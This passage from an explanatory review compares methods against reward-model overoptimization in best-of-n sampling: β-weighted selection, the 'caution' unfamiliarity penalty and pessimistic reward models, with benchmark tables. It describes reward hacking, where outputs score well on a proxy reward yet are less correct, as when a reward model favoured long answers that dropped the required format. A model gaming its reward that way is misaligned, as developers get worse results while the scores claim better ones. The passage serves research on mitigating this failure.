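For example, if proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8 and the weights rise from 0 at the cutoff to 10 at the top. The selected outputs have an average score of 0.93 and the same limit on their average error as best-of-13, whether the developer draws a thousand samples or a million. With β = 0.0002, the method matches best-of-133. In effect, β sets the amount of optimization, and increasing n only uses more computing. The ideal β depends on ε and on how often the reference policy produces good outputs, and the developer may not know either of these.

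The team tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 8,192 samples, and its accuracy essentially stayed level or rose as n grew. On grade-school mathematics with a weak reward model, best-of-8,192 made Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, 5.6% less accurate than a single draw, while the new method made it 0.9% more accurate. With a stronger reward model and a different policy, plain best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 64%, compared with 53% for the new method at its best β. Overall, plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well as the new method. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because the answers were simply right or wrong. Their theory also predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in that case.

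### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues consider that method too conservative because it restrains every unusual output equally, including those that really are better. Their method, caution, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. It trains only on the policy's ordinary answers, so it needs no labels and tends to predict badly on answers unlike them. The developer subtracts λ times the prediction error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

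They trained the network on GSM8K problems and tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. Each cell shows peak accuracy, then accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | With caution | Prediction error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

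Yu and colleagues say that GSM8K accuracy with caution rises at every n, but in their figures the final value is 1.5 percentage points below the highest. The decline nearly flattened on GSM8K but remained large on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

Surprisingly, the method in the last column gives the best results on both harder benchmarks even though it ignores the reward model's score. The paper's examples suggest that this is because the reward model favored long explanations that left out the required answer format, while the network favored answers that followed it. Caution may therefore help less with essays or conversation, which have no fixed format to recognize. It might also miss the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found, since 8% of ordinary answers take that form and it would look familiar.

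Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune the reward model itself. They train it to give the outputs that best-of-n selects with it low scores relative to a reference policy's outputs, while still predicting the human comparisons well. A weight on the comparisons determines how pessimistic the model becomes. On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of best-of-n against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy trained with PPO against the new reward model, without a KL penalty, performed well at a high KL. A KL limit chosen using an ordinary reward model could have stopped that training too early.

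### The case for still locating the peak

One objection to these methods is that they only replace one unknown, the location of the peak, with another, the best parameter setting. With the caution method, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 71.2% for λ = 0, where only the reward model counts, 76.0% for λ = 0.4, 81.0% for λ = 0.8, and 79.8% for λ = 1, where only the prediction error counts. True reward therefore peaks as λ varies, and finding that peak took checked answers. The best λ also differed between tasks, since λ = 1 beat the combined score on both harder benchmarks. Huang and colleagues likewise needed correct answers to pick the best β.

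The new parameter doesn't seem to need very precise tuning. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable penalties for disagreement worked about equally well, and with caution, λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.8 gave final accuracies within a percentage point of each other. But true reward is nearly flat around its peak in d, so a developer who locates that peak approximately also loses little.

The tested range may also end before the decline begins. Suppose true reward under best-of-n follows the earlier invented curve and peaks at about 1,400 samples. If an ensemble lowers the curve's coefficient β by only 20%, the peak moves to about 47,000 samples. An experiment that stops at 12,500 samples, as Coste and colleagues' did, would show no decline, and the developer couldn't tell whether the ensemble had delayed the decline or removed it.

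The fairest comparison is with a plain reward model when the developer stops optimizing at the peak of true reward. On GSM8K, caution's advantage is 9.6 percentage points at n = 512 but only 3.3 points when each method uses its best n. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the highest judged reward was 2.32 for single models and 2.65 for the ensemble with different pretraining. Both methods therefore raise the best attainable true reward and soften the decline, while Huang and colleagues' method mostly softens the decline.

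A developer can combine the two approaches by changing the score and then measuring true reward under the new one. The best stopping point may change, but missing it should reduce true reward less than before, just as overshooting did less harm with caution on GSM8K.
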